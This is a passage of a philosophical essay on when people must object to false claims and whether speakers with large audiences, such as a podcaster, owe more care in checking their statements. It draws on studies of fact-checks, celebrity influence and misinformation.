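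The same words seem to have worked better from some speakers than from others. But each group had only about fifty men, and slur use also seemed to fall slightly after the other three kinds of reply, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much status matters. It also measured language rather than belief, and a man can stop using a slur without changing his opinions. These men already knew that the word was offensive, whereas Theo would be telling Mara something she doesn't know.

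A larger trial on Reddit had less encouraging results. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, sent one automated reply to each of 2,955 users who had insulted someone. The replies ranged from apologies and jokes to scolding. Over the next week, these users were as likely to post another insult as users who had received no reply. Those who had insulted people most often posted fewer insults than expected, but insults did not make up a smaller share of their comments. Hemphill and colleagues call automated replies a viable tool, which is optimistic given that most users did not change their behavior.

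### A duty that belongs to a group

Suppose three people hear a colleague say, falsely, that the dean is resigning, and all three are equally able to correct him. If each is permitted but not required to object, nobody does wrong when they all stay silent. If each is required to object, two of them fail in their duty even when the third has already corrected him. Lackey avoids both results by giving the duty to the three together, so that any one of them can fulfil it for all. Each person's share depends on her knowledge, authority and security, and on what the others do.

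Lackey takes the idea of a shared duty from the philosopher Liam Murphy's work on helping others, but she rejects his view that nobody has to do more when others do less. If two people see two children drowning in a shallow pond and one refuses to help, the other must save both children. Doing only a fair share can even make things worse. For example, two witnesses might know that neither of two murder suspects is the man they saw. If one witness clears the first suspect and both say nothing about the second, the police may conclude that the second is guilty.

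The case of the dean does not prove that the duty belongs to a group, because each of the three could instead have an individual duty to correct the claim unless someone else does. That view gives the same verdict and makes clear that all three are at fault if nobody speaks. The clarity matters because people tend to feel less responsible when others are present, as the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley argued in their work on bystanders. If forty people share a duty, each may wait for another to act. Lackey can reply that Theo's share grows as the silence continues, but Mara may have moved on to the next item by then.

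### Letting someone form a false belief

Suppose instead that Mara has not said anything yet. Theo is sitting beside her as she reads the table, and he sees her write "deaths up" in her notes. She has made no claim for him to object to, but he can see what she is about to believe.

Schwengerer's *Epistemic Bystander* defines an epistemic bystander as someone who has the opportunity, competence and knowledge to prevent another person's false belief but does not. In one example, two friends at a dinner party agree that the comedian David Mitchell wrote the novel *Cloud Atlas*. A third friend knows that the novelist is a different David Mitchell and says nothing. In another, Aimee looks at a table and judges that it is red. The person next to her knows that the lighting makes it impossible to tell, but does not warn her.

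Schwengerer holds that the bystander does more than fail to help, because by staying silent he licenses a risky way of forming a belief. This is plausible when the believer knows he is there and would expect him to warn her, since she may take his silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. It is less plausible if Theo is watching Mara through a window and she has not seen him. Theo would still have a reason to knock on the glass, so an ordinary duty to help explains more of the cases.

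Schwengerer uses trivial examples so that moral concerns do not influence people's judgements. This has the same drawback as Lackey's inaccurate data set, because the silent dinner guest may just have been unhelpful. Theo's silence is easier to condemn because road deaths are at stake. Schwengerer also accepts that there can be good reasons for silence, such as keeping a surprise birthday party secret.

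### Sharing evidence under social pressure

Theo may have kept quiet because most people in the room oppose lower limits and would think less of him for defending them. Joshi, in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, argues that people have a duty to share their evidence in situations like this. Because of social pressure, a group hears many reasons for the popular view and few against it, so even someone who carefully weighs everything she has heard can end up with a distorted picture.

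Joshi imagines three engineers who look after a dam that their community badly wants to succeed. They all know that the materials are good and the structure is sound. One also knows that rain upstream has been unusually heavy, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. None of these problems alone shows that the dam will break, but together they do. Each engineer keeps quiet because she does not want to look like a naysayer.

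Suppose, for example, that the good news alone puts the odds of a break at 1 to 9, or 10 percent, and that each problem independently triples the odds. An engineer who knows about only one problem should put the odds at 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Someone who knew about all three should put them at 27 to 9, or 75 percent. Each engineer can reasonably think that the dam will probably hold, although their combined evidence shows that it will probably break.

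But each engineer should speak up anyway, because a 25 percent chance of disaster is alarming. Joshi's argument adds more when each person's evidence seems unimportant on its own. In another of his examples, Alice disagrees with her political group about crime, Bob about the minimum wage and Claire about abortion. Each agrees with the group on everything else and stays silent to avoid trouble or to avoid helping the other side. The group then looks unanimous on all three issues, so nobody learns that it may be wrong about each one.

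Joshi compares people who never speak up to a roommate who never does the dishes, since they benefit from other people's honesty without contributing. He thinks people can choose when to speak up and may stay silent when speaking would harm them too much, but they should be willing to lose some standing with their friends.

Hannon's *Is There a Duty to Speak Your Mind?* objects, among other things, that Joshi ties the duty to social pressure. An engineer who could report her doubts without suffering for it surely has at least as strong a duty to do so as one who would suffer. This is right, but Joshi can easily concede it, because social pressure can help to show where evidence is likely to be missing without being a condition of the duty.

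Hannon also asks why protecting the epistemic commons should require speaking up when it does not require editing Wikipedia or teaching critical thinking. One answer is that people must contribute in some way but can usually choose how. They lose that choice when they have evidence, as the cancer researcher does, which others urgently need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

### When the objector is wrong

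A more worrying objection is that people with false beliefs will also try to correct others. Believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory already think they are bravely exposing the truth. Hannon presents this as a dilemma. If the duty covers only real evidence, people will often be unable to tell when they have it. If it covers whatever people take to be evidence, sincere conspiracy theorists have a duty to spread their theories.

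In a more sympathetic case that Lackey discusses, a speaker knows that a colleague committed plagiarism and says so, but a listener has strong, misleading evidence that someone fabricated the charge. Lackey thinks the listener should object, even though the charge is true. That seems right, for the same reason that Mara may rely on a misprinted table when she votes if she has read it carefully.

Now suppose that Theo correctly tells the meeting that deaths fell, and Mara, who skipped the headings, contradicts him. She is just as sincere as Lackey's listener, but she should have checked first. A duty to object therefore depends on a duty of inquiry, which the conspiracy theorist usually neglects.

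How Mara objects also matters. If she says only that Theo is wrong, her colleagues learn nothing but her opinion. If she says that her table has 340 deaths on the left and 400 on the right, Theo can point to the headings. Joshi's duty is to share evidence, so Mara would fulfil it better by objecting the second way, which also gives other people a chance to find her mistake. Sharing evidence won't help with someone who treats every reply as part of a conspiracy, but most mistakes are more like Mara's.

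### Do corrections work?

Munger cites a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which some people held a false belief more firmly after seeing evidence against it. If this "backfire effect" were common, Theo might do harm by objecting.

Later research suggests that corrections rarely backfire. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired, although they chose divisive subjects. In 2021 they reported experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

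Other corrections wear off sooner. In 2022, John Carey and colleagues reported that fact-checks about COVID-19 reduced false beliefs in the United States, Britain and Canada, but the improvement did not last, even when people saw the fact-checks repeatedly. This may not matter much for Theo, because the vote is only two days away, but it matters more for vaccination, which people make decisions about over years.

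People in these studies read corrections that researchers showed them, which differs from hearing a colleague object at a meeting. A rough comparison is the earlier CBC experiment, where a critic's post reduced belief in the false story by about ten percentage points. If Theo's objection worked equally well on forty listeners, about four fewer would believe Mara's claim. At the earlier invented figure of $150 in expected harm per false believer, his one sentence would spare other people about $600 in harm.

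Some people will not change their minds, as Hannon points out, and arguing with them can damage friendships for nothing. But he notes that undecided people may be listening, so Theo's objection could be worthwhile even if Mara ignores it. If she does, he should stick to argument, as Yudkowsky recommends, and not try to force her to keep quiet. He would have much less reason to speak if he and Mara were alone and he knew nothing would persuade her. A false accusation against a friend is an exception. Lackey thinks a person may owe her friend public support even after others have corrected the record.

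### Speakers with something to lose

Suppose Theo is on a temporary contract and Mara decides whether to renew it. Joshi would excuse Theo for staying silent if speaking up required too great a sacrifice. On Schwengerer's account, Theo may not count as a bystander, because someone who is afraid or under threat may lack a real opportunity to speak. Schwengerer admits that such cases are not always clear-cut.

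Lackey would give Theo a smaller share of the duty because of his weak position. But she thinks each person's share grows when others stay silent, so it is unclear what he owes if his better-protected colleagues say nothing. High stakes can create a duty even for people with very little power. A poor prisoner might have to speak up if someone falsely accuses his cellmate of planning an escape.

Speaking up can also change a person's status. Lackey imagines being the only member of her department to say that a colleague has sexually harassed a student. She is a senior professor, but people may start to see her mainly as a woman making an accusation and trust her less, while her silent colleagues seem more trustworthy.

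The people with the best evidence, such as a junior employee who sees the accounts, often have the most to lose, so it would be unfair to leave the whole burden with them. Hannon suggests working harder to make dissent less risky, which Joshi also regards as part of the duty. A permanent member of staff could ask whether anyone has checked the columns, and Theo could tell her privately what he has noticed. Since Mara controls his contract, she should invite corrections and make clear that nobody will suffer for offering one.

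### When mistaken dissent is useful

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true. He thought even a completely false one was useful, because people who never have to defend the accepted view will hold it "in the manner of a prejudice" and hardly understand the reasons for it. Mara's mistake could help in this way if it led Theo to explain the table to colleagues who had accepted the right answer without knowing why it was right.

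The dissenter may not need to be sincere. Joshi thinks that people who disagree for the sake of it do little good, because they are usually wrong and nobody takes them seriously. Hannon replies that they can make a group examine its assumptions and encourage people with real doubts to speak. He mentions a story that the philosopher William Lycan spent a semester pretending to believe that mind and body are separate, so that he and his students would take the arguments for that view seriously. But pretending to have doubts about a public matter can mislead people, so it is better to say that one is playing devil's advocate.

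Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) shows another way mistaken people can help a group. In its computer models, scientists choose between two treatments without knowing which is better. Each uses the one that seems better to her and shares her results with her contacts. If everyone sees every result, a chance run of poor results for the better treatment can lead them all to abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that share less information, or whose members are more stubborn, keep testing both treatments for longer and more often settle on the right one. But if members are very stubborn and also share little, they can disagree for too long.

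Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s, the idea turned out to be largely right. If a few more researchers had stuck with it, the discovery might have come decades earlier. But Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that sharing less information helps only in a narrow range of these models, where the problem is especially hard.

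Stubborn scientists are useful in these models because they collect evidence that others would not. Mara has only misread evidence that already exists, so her mistake does not help in this way. Even if her dissent were useful, that would give Theo no reason to stay silent, since Mill wanted people to contest opinions "vigorously and earnestly."

### Must people keep an open mind?

If Theo objects, Mara may answer with an argument of her own. Joshi and McKenna argue in *The Duty to Listen* that people have an imperfect duty to listen critically, because speaking up does little for the epistemic commons if nobody listens. Good listeners reject bad arguments, accept good ones and help speakers improve the rest.

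In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl argues that people often have no duty to engage with arguments against what they know. On his definition, to be open-minded towards an argument, a person must be willing to lose confidence in her belief if she spends significant time on the argument, finds every step convincing and cannot find a flaw. He argues that a person who knows an argument is misleading should not be willing to let it change her mind. Most people who see a clever "proof" that 1 equals 0 cannot find the error, but they still know that the conclusion is false. Fantl thinks the same can be true of controversial questions in politics, religion and science.

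She could engage with a closed mind instead, but Fantl thinks this often requires her to be insincere, disrespectful or ineffective, so he concludes that it is often better not to engage. He makes exceptions for correcting easily corrected errors, calling out demeaning speech and standing by marginalised groups. Theo's case falls under the first exception, so Fantl's view does not excuse Theo's silence.

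The danger is that Mara also thinks she knows the truth about speed limits. Fantl's rule applies only to people who really do know, but she cannot tell from her own point of view that she is not one of them. Fantl partly answers this by saying that an argument that seems flawless should count for least when it uses methods the listener cannot reliably judge, because she would probably miss any flaw. A voter with no training in statistics might therefore keep her view after reading a technical paper she cannot fault. Theo argues that the later year is on the left. Mara, unlike the voter, can check the argument, so if she looks and finds nothing wrong, she should change her mind.

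## Whether a large audience creates a stronger duty

At the staff meeting, Theo can point to the column headings before Mara's mistake goes any further. When she makes the same claim on her podcast, a million people hear it and nobody interrupts her. Many people would say that she should take more care before the podcast than before the meeting. The argument for that view runs:

1. People with large audiences change what many others believe and do.
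2. The more harm a person can foresee from a mistake, the more care she should take to avoid it.
3. Checking costs a person with a large audience little compared with the harm it could prevent.
4. So she owes more checking than a person with a small audience.

The first premise is a factual claim. It needs evidence, because plenty of people listen to a podcast without believing it.

### Two sources of epistemic power

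Almost everyone has some epistemic power, but celebrities have far more than most. Archer and colleagues trace it to two sources, credibility and attention.

A speaker has credibility if people take her for a reliable source, whether or not she is one. The evidence that fame makes people credible is mixed. Knoll and Matthes pooled many studies of celebrity endorsements and found that the endorsements improved people's attitudes but on average did not change their intentions. In a survey by Freed and colleagues, 24 percent of parents gave some credibility to what celebrities say about vaccine safety, but only 2 percent gave it a lot. Fans, and people who rarely think about politics, seem easier to persuade.

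Attention can give a person power even if nobody trusts her. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, drew attention to his anti-technology manifesto by threatening to keep bombing until a major newspaper printed it. The threat probably did not make him seem trustworthy, but it put his ideas in front of people disposed to like them. A celebrity can also use attention to direct people to someone else's ideas, as Robert De Niro did when he encouraged television viewers to watch an anti-vaccination film. Attention also affects which subjects people discuss. The activist Tarana Burke was using the phrase "me too" about sexual assault in 2007, but it attracted wide attention only after famous actors such as Alyssa Milano took it up.

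Other people can do little to restrain this kind of power. Archer and colleagues point out that formal rules govern the influence of money on politics but not that of celebrities, and that criticizing a celebrity in public brings her more attention. If so, Mara's own sense of what she owes her listeners may be the main check on what she tells them.

### Do audiences act on what they hear?

In 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had undergone a mastectomy after a genetic test showed she had a high chance of breast cancer, and she urged other women to find out their chances. Over the next fifteen days, the number of American women taking the same test rose by 64 percent, according to an observational study by Desai and Jena. Given the timing, her article probably caused the increase, but the number of tests does not show how many of the women needed one.

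Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, two Fox News hosts gave similar audiences opposite messages. *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity* ran back to back, had about four million viewers each, and had covered similar subjects in similar ways in 2019. Tucker Carlson began warning in late January 2020 that COVID-19 was a serious threat, while Sean Hannity barely mentioned it for most of February and played it down in early March. The two programmes' coverage converged by the middle of that month.

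In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) asked 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for instance by washing their hands more often or cancelling a trip. Hannity's viewers reported doing so about four days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's about three days earlier.

People who did not want to worry about the virus may have preferred Hannity, so the researchers looked for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with opinions. In areas where Fox News is popular, more people watch Hannity if local households tend to have the television on when his show airs. Using only the differences predicted by the combination of these two factors, the researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson led to 26 percent more COVID-19 deaths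 by 28 March and 33 percent more by 11 April. A simpler comparison of counties gave estimates of only 4 and 9 percent.

These estimates are far apart, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The larger ones also assume that the viewing habits affected deaths only through these two programmes. But the order of events is consistent with an effect. The gap between the programmes was widest in mid-February, the gap in viewers' behaviour peaked about two weeks later, and the gaps in cases and deaths followed. The comparison can't separate the harm Hannity did from the good Carlson did, since it measures only the difference between the two programmes' effects.

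A newer example is the 22 September 2025 White House briefing at which President Donald Trump linked taking the painkiller acetaminophen (Tylenol) in pregnancy to autism and made claims about leucovorin, an unproven autism treatment. Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett compared later prescriptions with what earlier trends predicted. The medical service Epocrates reports that acetaminophen orders for pregnant emergency patients fell by about 10 percent, while new leucovorin prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 rose by 71 percent. Acetaminophen orders for women of the same age who were not pregnant did not change significantly. No new trial data or formal guideline revisions appeared in that period, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026). But a president also speaks with the authority of his office, so the case does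 not isolate the effect of audience size.

### Experiments with famous accounts

*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in Indonesia in 2015 and 2016. The researchers recruited 46 celebrities and organizations, with over 11 million Twitter followers in total, and 1,032 ordinary people, mostly students. All of them let the researchers tweet about vaccination from their accounts, drawing on 550 messages that the health ministry had approved.

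The trial made use of the way Twitter then displayed retweets. A user who received one saw who had written the message and who had passed it on, but nobody in between. Sometimes a celebrity's account posted a message directly, and sometimes it retweeted one from a student. When a follower retweeted the message, that follower's own followers saw the celebrity's name only if the celebrity's account had posted it directly. They liked or retweeted the message 72 percent more often when they could see the celebrity's name. The celebrities' direct followers were three times as likely to respond to a message the celebrity appeared to have written as to one the celebrity had retweeted.

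Effects outside Twitter were much smaller. The researchers surveyed 2,441 users by phone between two rounds of tweets. Seeing about fifteen more of the tweets made people 4 percent more likely to know that Indonesia produces its own vaccines, a fact that 58 percent knew overall. Their knowledge of three other facts about vaccination did not improve. The researchers found no effect on people's own vaccination decisions, though the survey was too small to rule out a substantial one.

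*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on online personalities rather than conventional celebrities. From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Participants found creators who mostly posted about subjects other than politics more informative and trustworthy than political creators, and the less political creators' political videos each had a larger effect. If that holds for podcasts, Mara's listeners may be more open to her views on speed limits when her show is usually about cooking. But the experiment measured political attitudes, which can change without anyone coming to believe something false.

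In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used an app to hide political leaders' posts from randomly chosen X users. These users became less susceptible to misinformation and shared less content from low-credibility sources.

### Reach without fame, and harm without falsehood

Some of the people who spread the most misinformation are not famous. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2020 election campaign. Only 2,107 of them, or 0.3 percent, posted 80 percent of the group's links to fake news sites. Their average age was 58, and about three quarters of their tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand. About 5 percent of the voters studied followed at least one of the 2,107.

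The researchers did not measure whether followers believed what they saw, and they defined fake news by its source, so some of the links may have led to true stories. But the findings show that a person can gain reach by posting constantly as well as by being well known, so a retired voter who shares forty links a day may also need to think about her audience.

A speaker with a large audience can do harm without saying anything false. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much 13,206 links reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated in early 2021. They tested 130 headlines in experiments, used the results to predict how persuasive each of the other links would be, and multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had viewed the link.

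Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine, but they received only 0.3 percent of the views. The news service CIDRAP reports the researchers' estimate that the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while the unflagged links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The most viewed unflagged link was a *Chicago Tribune* article whose headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that officials were investigating why. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) puts the article's views at 54.9 million, over six times as many as all the flagged links together.

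These figures are predictions about intentions, not counts of people who refused a vaccine, but they suggest that an editor with millions of readers should consider what a headline will lead people to believe as well as whether it is true. Mara should do the same with her own statements. If she said only that "one column shows 340 deaths and the next shows 400," she would be accurate, but most of her listeners would still conclude that deaths had risen.

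The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. Large audiences often respond, but usually only a small fraction of their members do, and that fraction varies widely with the speaker and the subject.

### Scaling up one false belief

A broadcast can cause a large expected loss even if only a small fraction of the audience believes it. On the invented figures used earlier for a close vote, one person with Mara's false belief causes an expected loss of $150. If 1 percent of her million listeners adopt it, the expected loss from those 10,000 people is about $1.5 million. This is equivalent to a 1 in 20,000 chance that her episode changes the result, which would do as much harm as the loss of 3,000 lives.

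The 1 percent is also a guess, but experiments have found effects of similar size. In the Indonesian trial, fifteen tweets raised knowledge of one fact by about two percentage points. In the vaccine experiments, false claims lowered people's intention to be vaccinated by 1.5 points.

Multiplying by the number of believers can give the wrong answer because it counts listeners who would have picked up the belief anyway. If half of the 10,000 would have heard the same claim from another host, Mara's episode adds only $750,000. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that about three quarters of the fake news a typical follower of supersharers could see came from other accounts, and that only 11 percent of followers would have had none without the supersharers. But if we leave out listeners who would have been misled anyway, two hosts with the same audience could each say that the other would have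 misled it, and neither would be held responsible for the harm.

Multiplying the average loss from one changed vote by the number of votes changed can also give a total larger than everything at stake. Suppose a town of 10,000 people holds a vote in which the worse outcome would cost each person $100, or $1 million in total, and one vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. Changing one vote for the worse costs the town $1,000 on average. If a local radio host changes 2,000 votes, multiplication gives a loss of $2 million, twice what the town could lose. The method works for Mara because, on the earlier figures, her 10,000 listeners change only about 500 votes out of 150 million.

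Who hears an accusation matters more than how many people hear it. If Mara tells an author's employer that he stole a passage, he may lose his job. If she tells a million people who have never heard of him, he may lose less, although it will be much harder for him to give them all his side.

Medical claims can be deadly even if almost everyone ignores them. In March 2020 a man in Arizona died after drinking chloroquine phosphate to protect himself from COVID-19. His wife said they had watched Trump promote chloroquine as a treatment. If one person in a million would react to a claim so drastically, a speaker can be almost certain that none of forty colleagues will, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of a million listeners will. Broadcasting a claim can therefore be reckless even when it would be safe to make the same claim to a small group.

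### Harm the speaker could foresee

The second premise covers only foreseeable harm. Suppose Mara has no podcast and posts her claim to forty followers, and a famous singer then shares it with millions. Before she posted, she owed the care that suits an audience of forty. Once she sees how far the claim has spread, she has a stronger reason to retract it, but it would be unfair to say she should have prepared for an audience she had no reason to expect.

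Some effects are too indirect for anyone to foresee. In the experiment with online creators, the researchers told some participants to follow non-political creators, and those participants became more conservative. This was probably because left-leaning participants spent more time on social media while right-leaning content was becoming more common there. The non-political creators could hardly have known this, and they did nothing wrong by posting their videos.

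Mara may owe each listener, considered alone, exactly the care she owes each colleague, but that doesn't seem enough reason to reject the second premise. A cook who feeds a school has to store meat more carefully than someone making his own lunch, even though no child matters more than he does, because one lapse in the school kitchen can make hundreds of people ill and one precaution protects them all.

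### What checking costs

The cook's precaution also explains the third premise. Mara needs a minute to read the column headings whether she addresses forty people or a million, but the benefit of reading them grows with the number of people who would believe her. The table assumes that 1 percent of an audience adopts her claim, that there is a 2 percent chance she has misread her source, that a check would reveal the mistake, and that her time is worth $20 an hour.

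| Audience | New believers | Expected loss if the claim is false | Value of a check to other people | Time the check could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $150 | $3 | 9 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 | $1,500 | $30 | 1.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 | $15,000 | $300 | 15 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $1.5 million | $30,000 | 1,500 hours |

Given the last figure, Mara has almost no excuse for not spending a minute on the table, and for a harder question she could reasonably pay a researcher for a week. She does not have to study the table for 1,500 hours, though. She should stop when more work is unlikely to change what she says, which in her case is after about a minute.

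Audience size is only a rough guide to the strength of the duty, because some audiences trust the speaker more. If ten of Mara's forty colleagues at the meeting believe her, she has done as much expected harm as if she had addressed a thousand strangers and ten had believed her. A family doctor with two thousand patients may need to be more careful about medicine than a comedian with fifty thousand fans.

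The third premise is weaker for someone who talks for a living. A three-hour episode might contain 300 factual claims, and spending an hour on each would take nearly two months of full-time work. But most of them carry no such stakes. Nobody suffers if Mara gives the wrong year for a film, so she can concentrate on the few claims that listeners might vote on, take as medical advice or hold against somebody.

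Taking care can also reduce a speaker's influence. In the Indonesian trial, tweets that cited a health authority or other source received 27 percent fewer retweets than those that did not. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people may pass on a message partly to show that they can spot good information, which is less impressive when the message names its source. Whatever the reason, a host who wants to grow her audience has a motive to leave her sources out. Her listeners need them to check what she says, so she should usually include them even if she reaches fewer people.

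### What celebrities owe

The argument so far is that everyone should take care in proportion to the harm a mistake could do. People whom many others believe should therefore take more care, but famous people have no special duty. In *On the Uses and Abuses of Celebrity Epistemic Power*, Archer, Alfano and Dennis consider whether fame brings further duties, especially in a pandemic, and describe three ways such duties could arise.

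The first argument starts from the fact that people often imitate those they admire. Christopher Wellman argues that celebrities therefore have a special duty to be good role models. For Mara, this might mean reading the column headings aloud so that her listeners learn to look at them too.

The second argument is based on epistemic power, the ability to influence what many others believe. A person with this power should not misuse it, and so should do some research before she speaks publicly on a subject. This is close to the argument from foreseeable harm.

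The remaining route is coordination, which has nothing to do with virtue or knowledge. Many people will follow a rule only if they expect enough others to follow it and think that others expect the same of them. In a village they can see what others do, but in a large country they need a signal that everyone notices. When a medieval clock tower rang, the townspeople learned the time and knew that the others had heard it too. A celebrity whom everyone watches can provide such a signal for a rule like staying at home during an outbreak. Archer, Alfano and Dennis compare her to an exercise instructor, who needs to know the right movements but not the physiology behind them.

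That comparison also shows the limits of this argument, because somebody has to choose the right movements. If Mara urged her listeners to ignore the new speed limit, she could coordinate them just as effectively.

From these routes they derive a negative duty not to spread misinformation or direct people to untrustworthy sources, both because misinformation harms people and because it wrongs experts, who get less attention and trust than they deserve. They cite an analysis of 225 false or misleading claims about COVID-19 from early 2020, in which politicians, celebrities and other public figures made or spread 20 percent of the claims but attracted 69 percent of the social media engagement. The first reason seems much stronger. If a famous actor persuades people that radio masts cause a disease, the people who fall ill have a far more serious complaint than the epidemiologists do.

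Archer, Alfano and Dennis are reluctant to say that celebrities must research every topic before they discuss it, because such a duty could limit much of what is valuable in self-expression. They prefer the narrower duty not to spread misinformation. But Mara believes her claim, so she can follow the narrower duty only by checking it. In practice, this duty requires her to research any claim that could do serious harm, though she can still say what she likes about films without researching them.

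They also think that a celebrity who has spread misinformation must try to repair the damage, for instance by saying publicly that her claim was false or unfounded. They treat this duty as making amends for wrongdoing, so it would not apply to a careful host who was misled by a misprint. The host should still correct the claim, just as the driver with the faulty strap should still clear the road.

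Staying silent would satisfy the negative duty. In March 2020 a reporter asked Jürgen Klopp, then the manager of Liverpool Football Club, about the coronavirus. Klopp scolded him, saying that famous people's opinions on such matters were unimportant and that people with knowledge should talk about them. Archer, Alfano and Dennis argue that people who receive attention they do not deserve on a topic also have an imperfect duty to redirect it to those who do deserve it. A celebrity can usually choose when to do so, but the duty may become perfect in a pandemic, particularly when someone asks her about the disease. Klopp could have named a public health service and told fans to follow its advice.

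This request is modest when the celebrity can easily tell who the experts are. It is harder to satisfy on a question like speed limits, which depends partly on how much travel time a life is worth. A host who interviews guests, as the American podcaster Joe Rogan does, also redirects attention, so whether the host satisfies the request depends on the choice of guest.

### "Listeners can judge for themselves"

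Adults are responsible for what they believe, and nobody forces them to trust a podcaster. Television networks have made a similar argument in court. Fox News successfully defended one of its hosts against a defamation claim by arguing that viewers can tell from the general tone of his programme that he is not stating actual facts. MSNBC won a case with much the same argument.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether viewers see it that way. They asked 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News and MSNBC to guess a past statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases, and offered a gift card for a close guess. To prepare, each viewer could watch one of four clips from the relevant week, two from straight news programmes and two from opinion programmes. About 75 percent of the Fox News viewers and 60 percent of the MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme. Raising the prize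 from $10 to $100 made no difference.

Many people evidently turn to opinion hosts for facts. Among the Fox viewers, 70 percent said that an opinion programme was at least as likely as the straight news to contain the answer, as did 57 percent of the MSNBC viewers. Some viewers may still have picked the most entertaining clip because they thought none would help.

Mara's podcast listeners also can't check her reading of the table, because they have only her description of it. Theo could correct her because he had the table in front of him. If she posts it and explains how she read it, her listeners can help check her reading, and she can more reasonably say that they should have used their own judgement.

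The calculation already allows for listeners who think for themselves. Mara's expected harm is $1.5 million rather than $150 million because 99 percent of her audience did not adopt the belief. The rest may be partly to blame for trusting her, but she still bears her share, just as a shop that sells a cracked ladder is still at fault when customers should have inspected it. Besides, the people who die on faster roads may never have heard of the podcast.

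### Fame is not a public office

A minister takes an oath and accepts responsibilities along with her power, but a singer who only wanted to sing has accepted no such responsibilities. Spurgin argues that making every celebrity a role model would deny them the privacy that people need to live as they choose. He thinks people acquire a role model's obligations by taking on a role that involves them, as teachers and parents do, or by putting themselves forward as examples.

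This is a good objection to the first route, but a weak one to a duty to check public claims. Mara doesn't have to give up any privacy to read the column headings. She can also avoid the duty by not discussing speed limits on air. If she does discuss them, she has chosen to address a million people, even if she never chose to be famous.

Wellman adds that some special duties arise without anyone's consent, for instance when a person is uniquely well placed to help. A hiker who is the only person near an injured stranger has a duty to help. This point supports a duty to redirect attention in an emergency, when one sentence from a celebrity might save lives. It gives less support to a standing duty to campaign. Suppose a passer-by films a woman falling into a fountain, and a million people start following her. She doesn't owe them public health messages, but if she decides to tell them how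 to treat a fever, she should first check that her advice is correct.

### Amateurs and experts

A more worrying objection is that conscientious amateurs would fall silent. Scrupulous hosts might drop every serious subject while careless ones carried on, and audiences would be worse informed. People with official credentials would then dominate public debate, even when they were mistaken.

Archer, Alfano and Dennis reply that a person can have a right to do wrong. A celebrity who speaks without doing any research may act wrongly, yet it would also be wrong for the state to stop her. The distinction is sound, but they add that silencing people who spread misinformation may sometimes be justified, and mention that Twitter deleted a video Trump had shared about a supposed COVID-19 cure. An amateur who hopes the duty will stay purely moral may not find this very reassuring.

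A better reply, based on the same calculation, is that silence can also leave people worse off. If Mara's claim were true, hearing it would make the same 10,000 listeners more likely to choose the better side, which would be worth about $1.5 million. If she is 90 percent likely to be right, speaking does $1.2 million of expected good. So if she is concerned about consequences, she should do the easy checks and then say what she thinks and how sure she is, rather than keep quiet until she is certain.

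The duty also doesn't require her always to side with experts. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, even experts such as Anthony Fauci suggested for much of February 2020 that the virus would probably be contained. If Carlson had repeated that reassurance, his viewers might not have taken precautions earlier than others. He is not a model of care, since he later hosted a virologist who alleged that the virus was a Chinese bioweapon. But his early warnings show why the duty should be about evidence rather than credentials. An amateur can meet it by showing her figures, saying what most experts think and explaining why she disagrees.

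### Clifford's village alehouse

Clifford would object to the focus on famous people. He insists that "no obscurity of station" lets anyone escape the duty to question what they believe. He says a working man's wife may pass on to her children beliefs that will hold society together or tear it apart. People who come to think of accuracy as a duty for celebrities may decide that their own carelessness is harmless.

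The supersharers support his worry, since they were ordinary voters. The poll in the Rainey Center's *Young voters get their politics from creators* (2026) supports it too, though it also gives evidence against it. Of the 1,017 registered American voters polled, 35 percent said they get news or political information from influencers, creators or podcasters very or somewhat often. It is becoming harder to distinguish a private citizen with opinions from a broadcaster.

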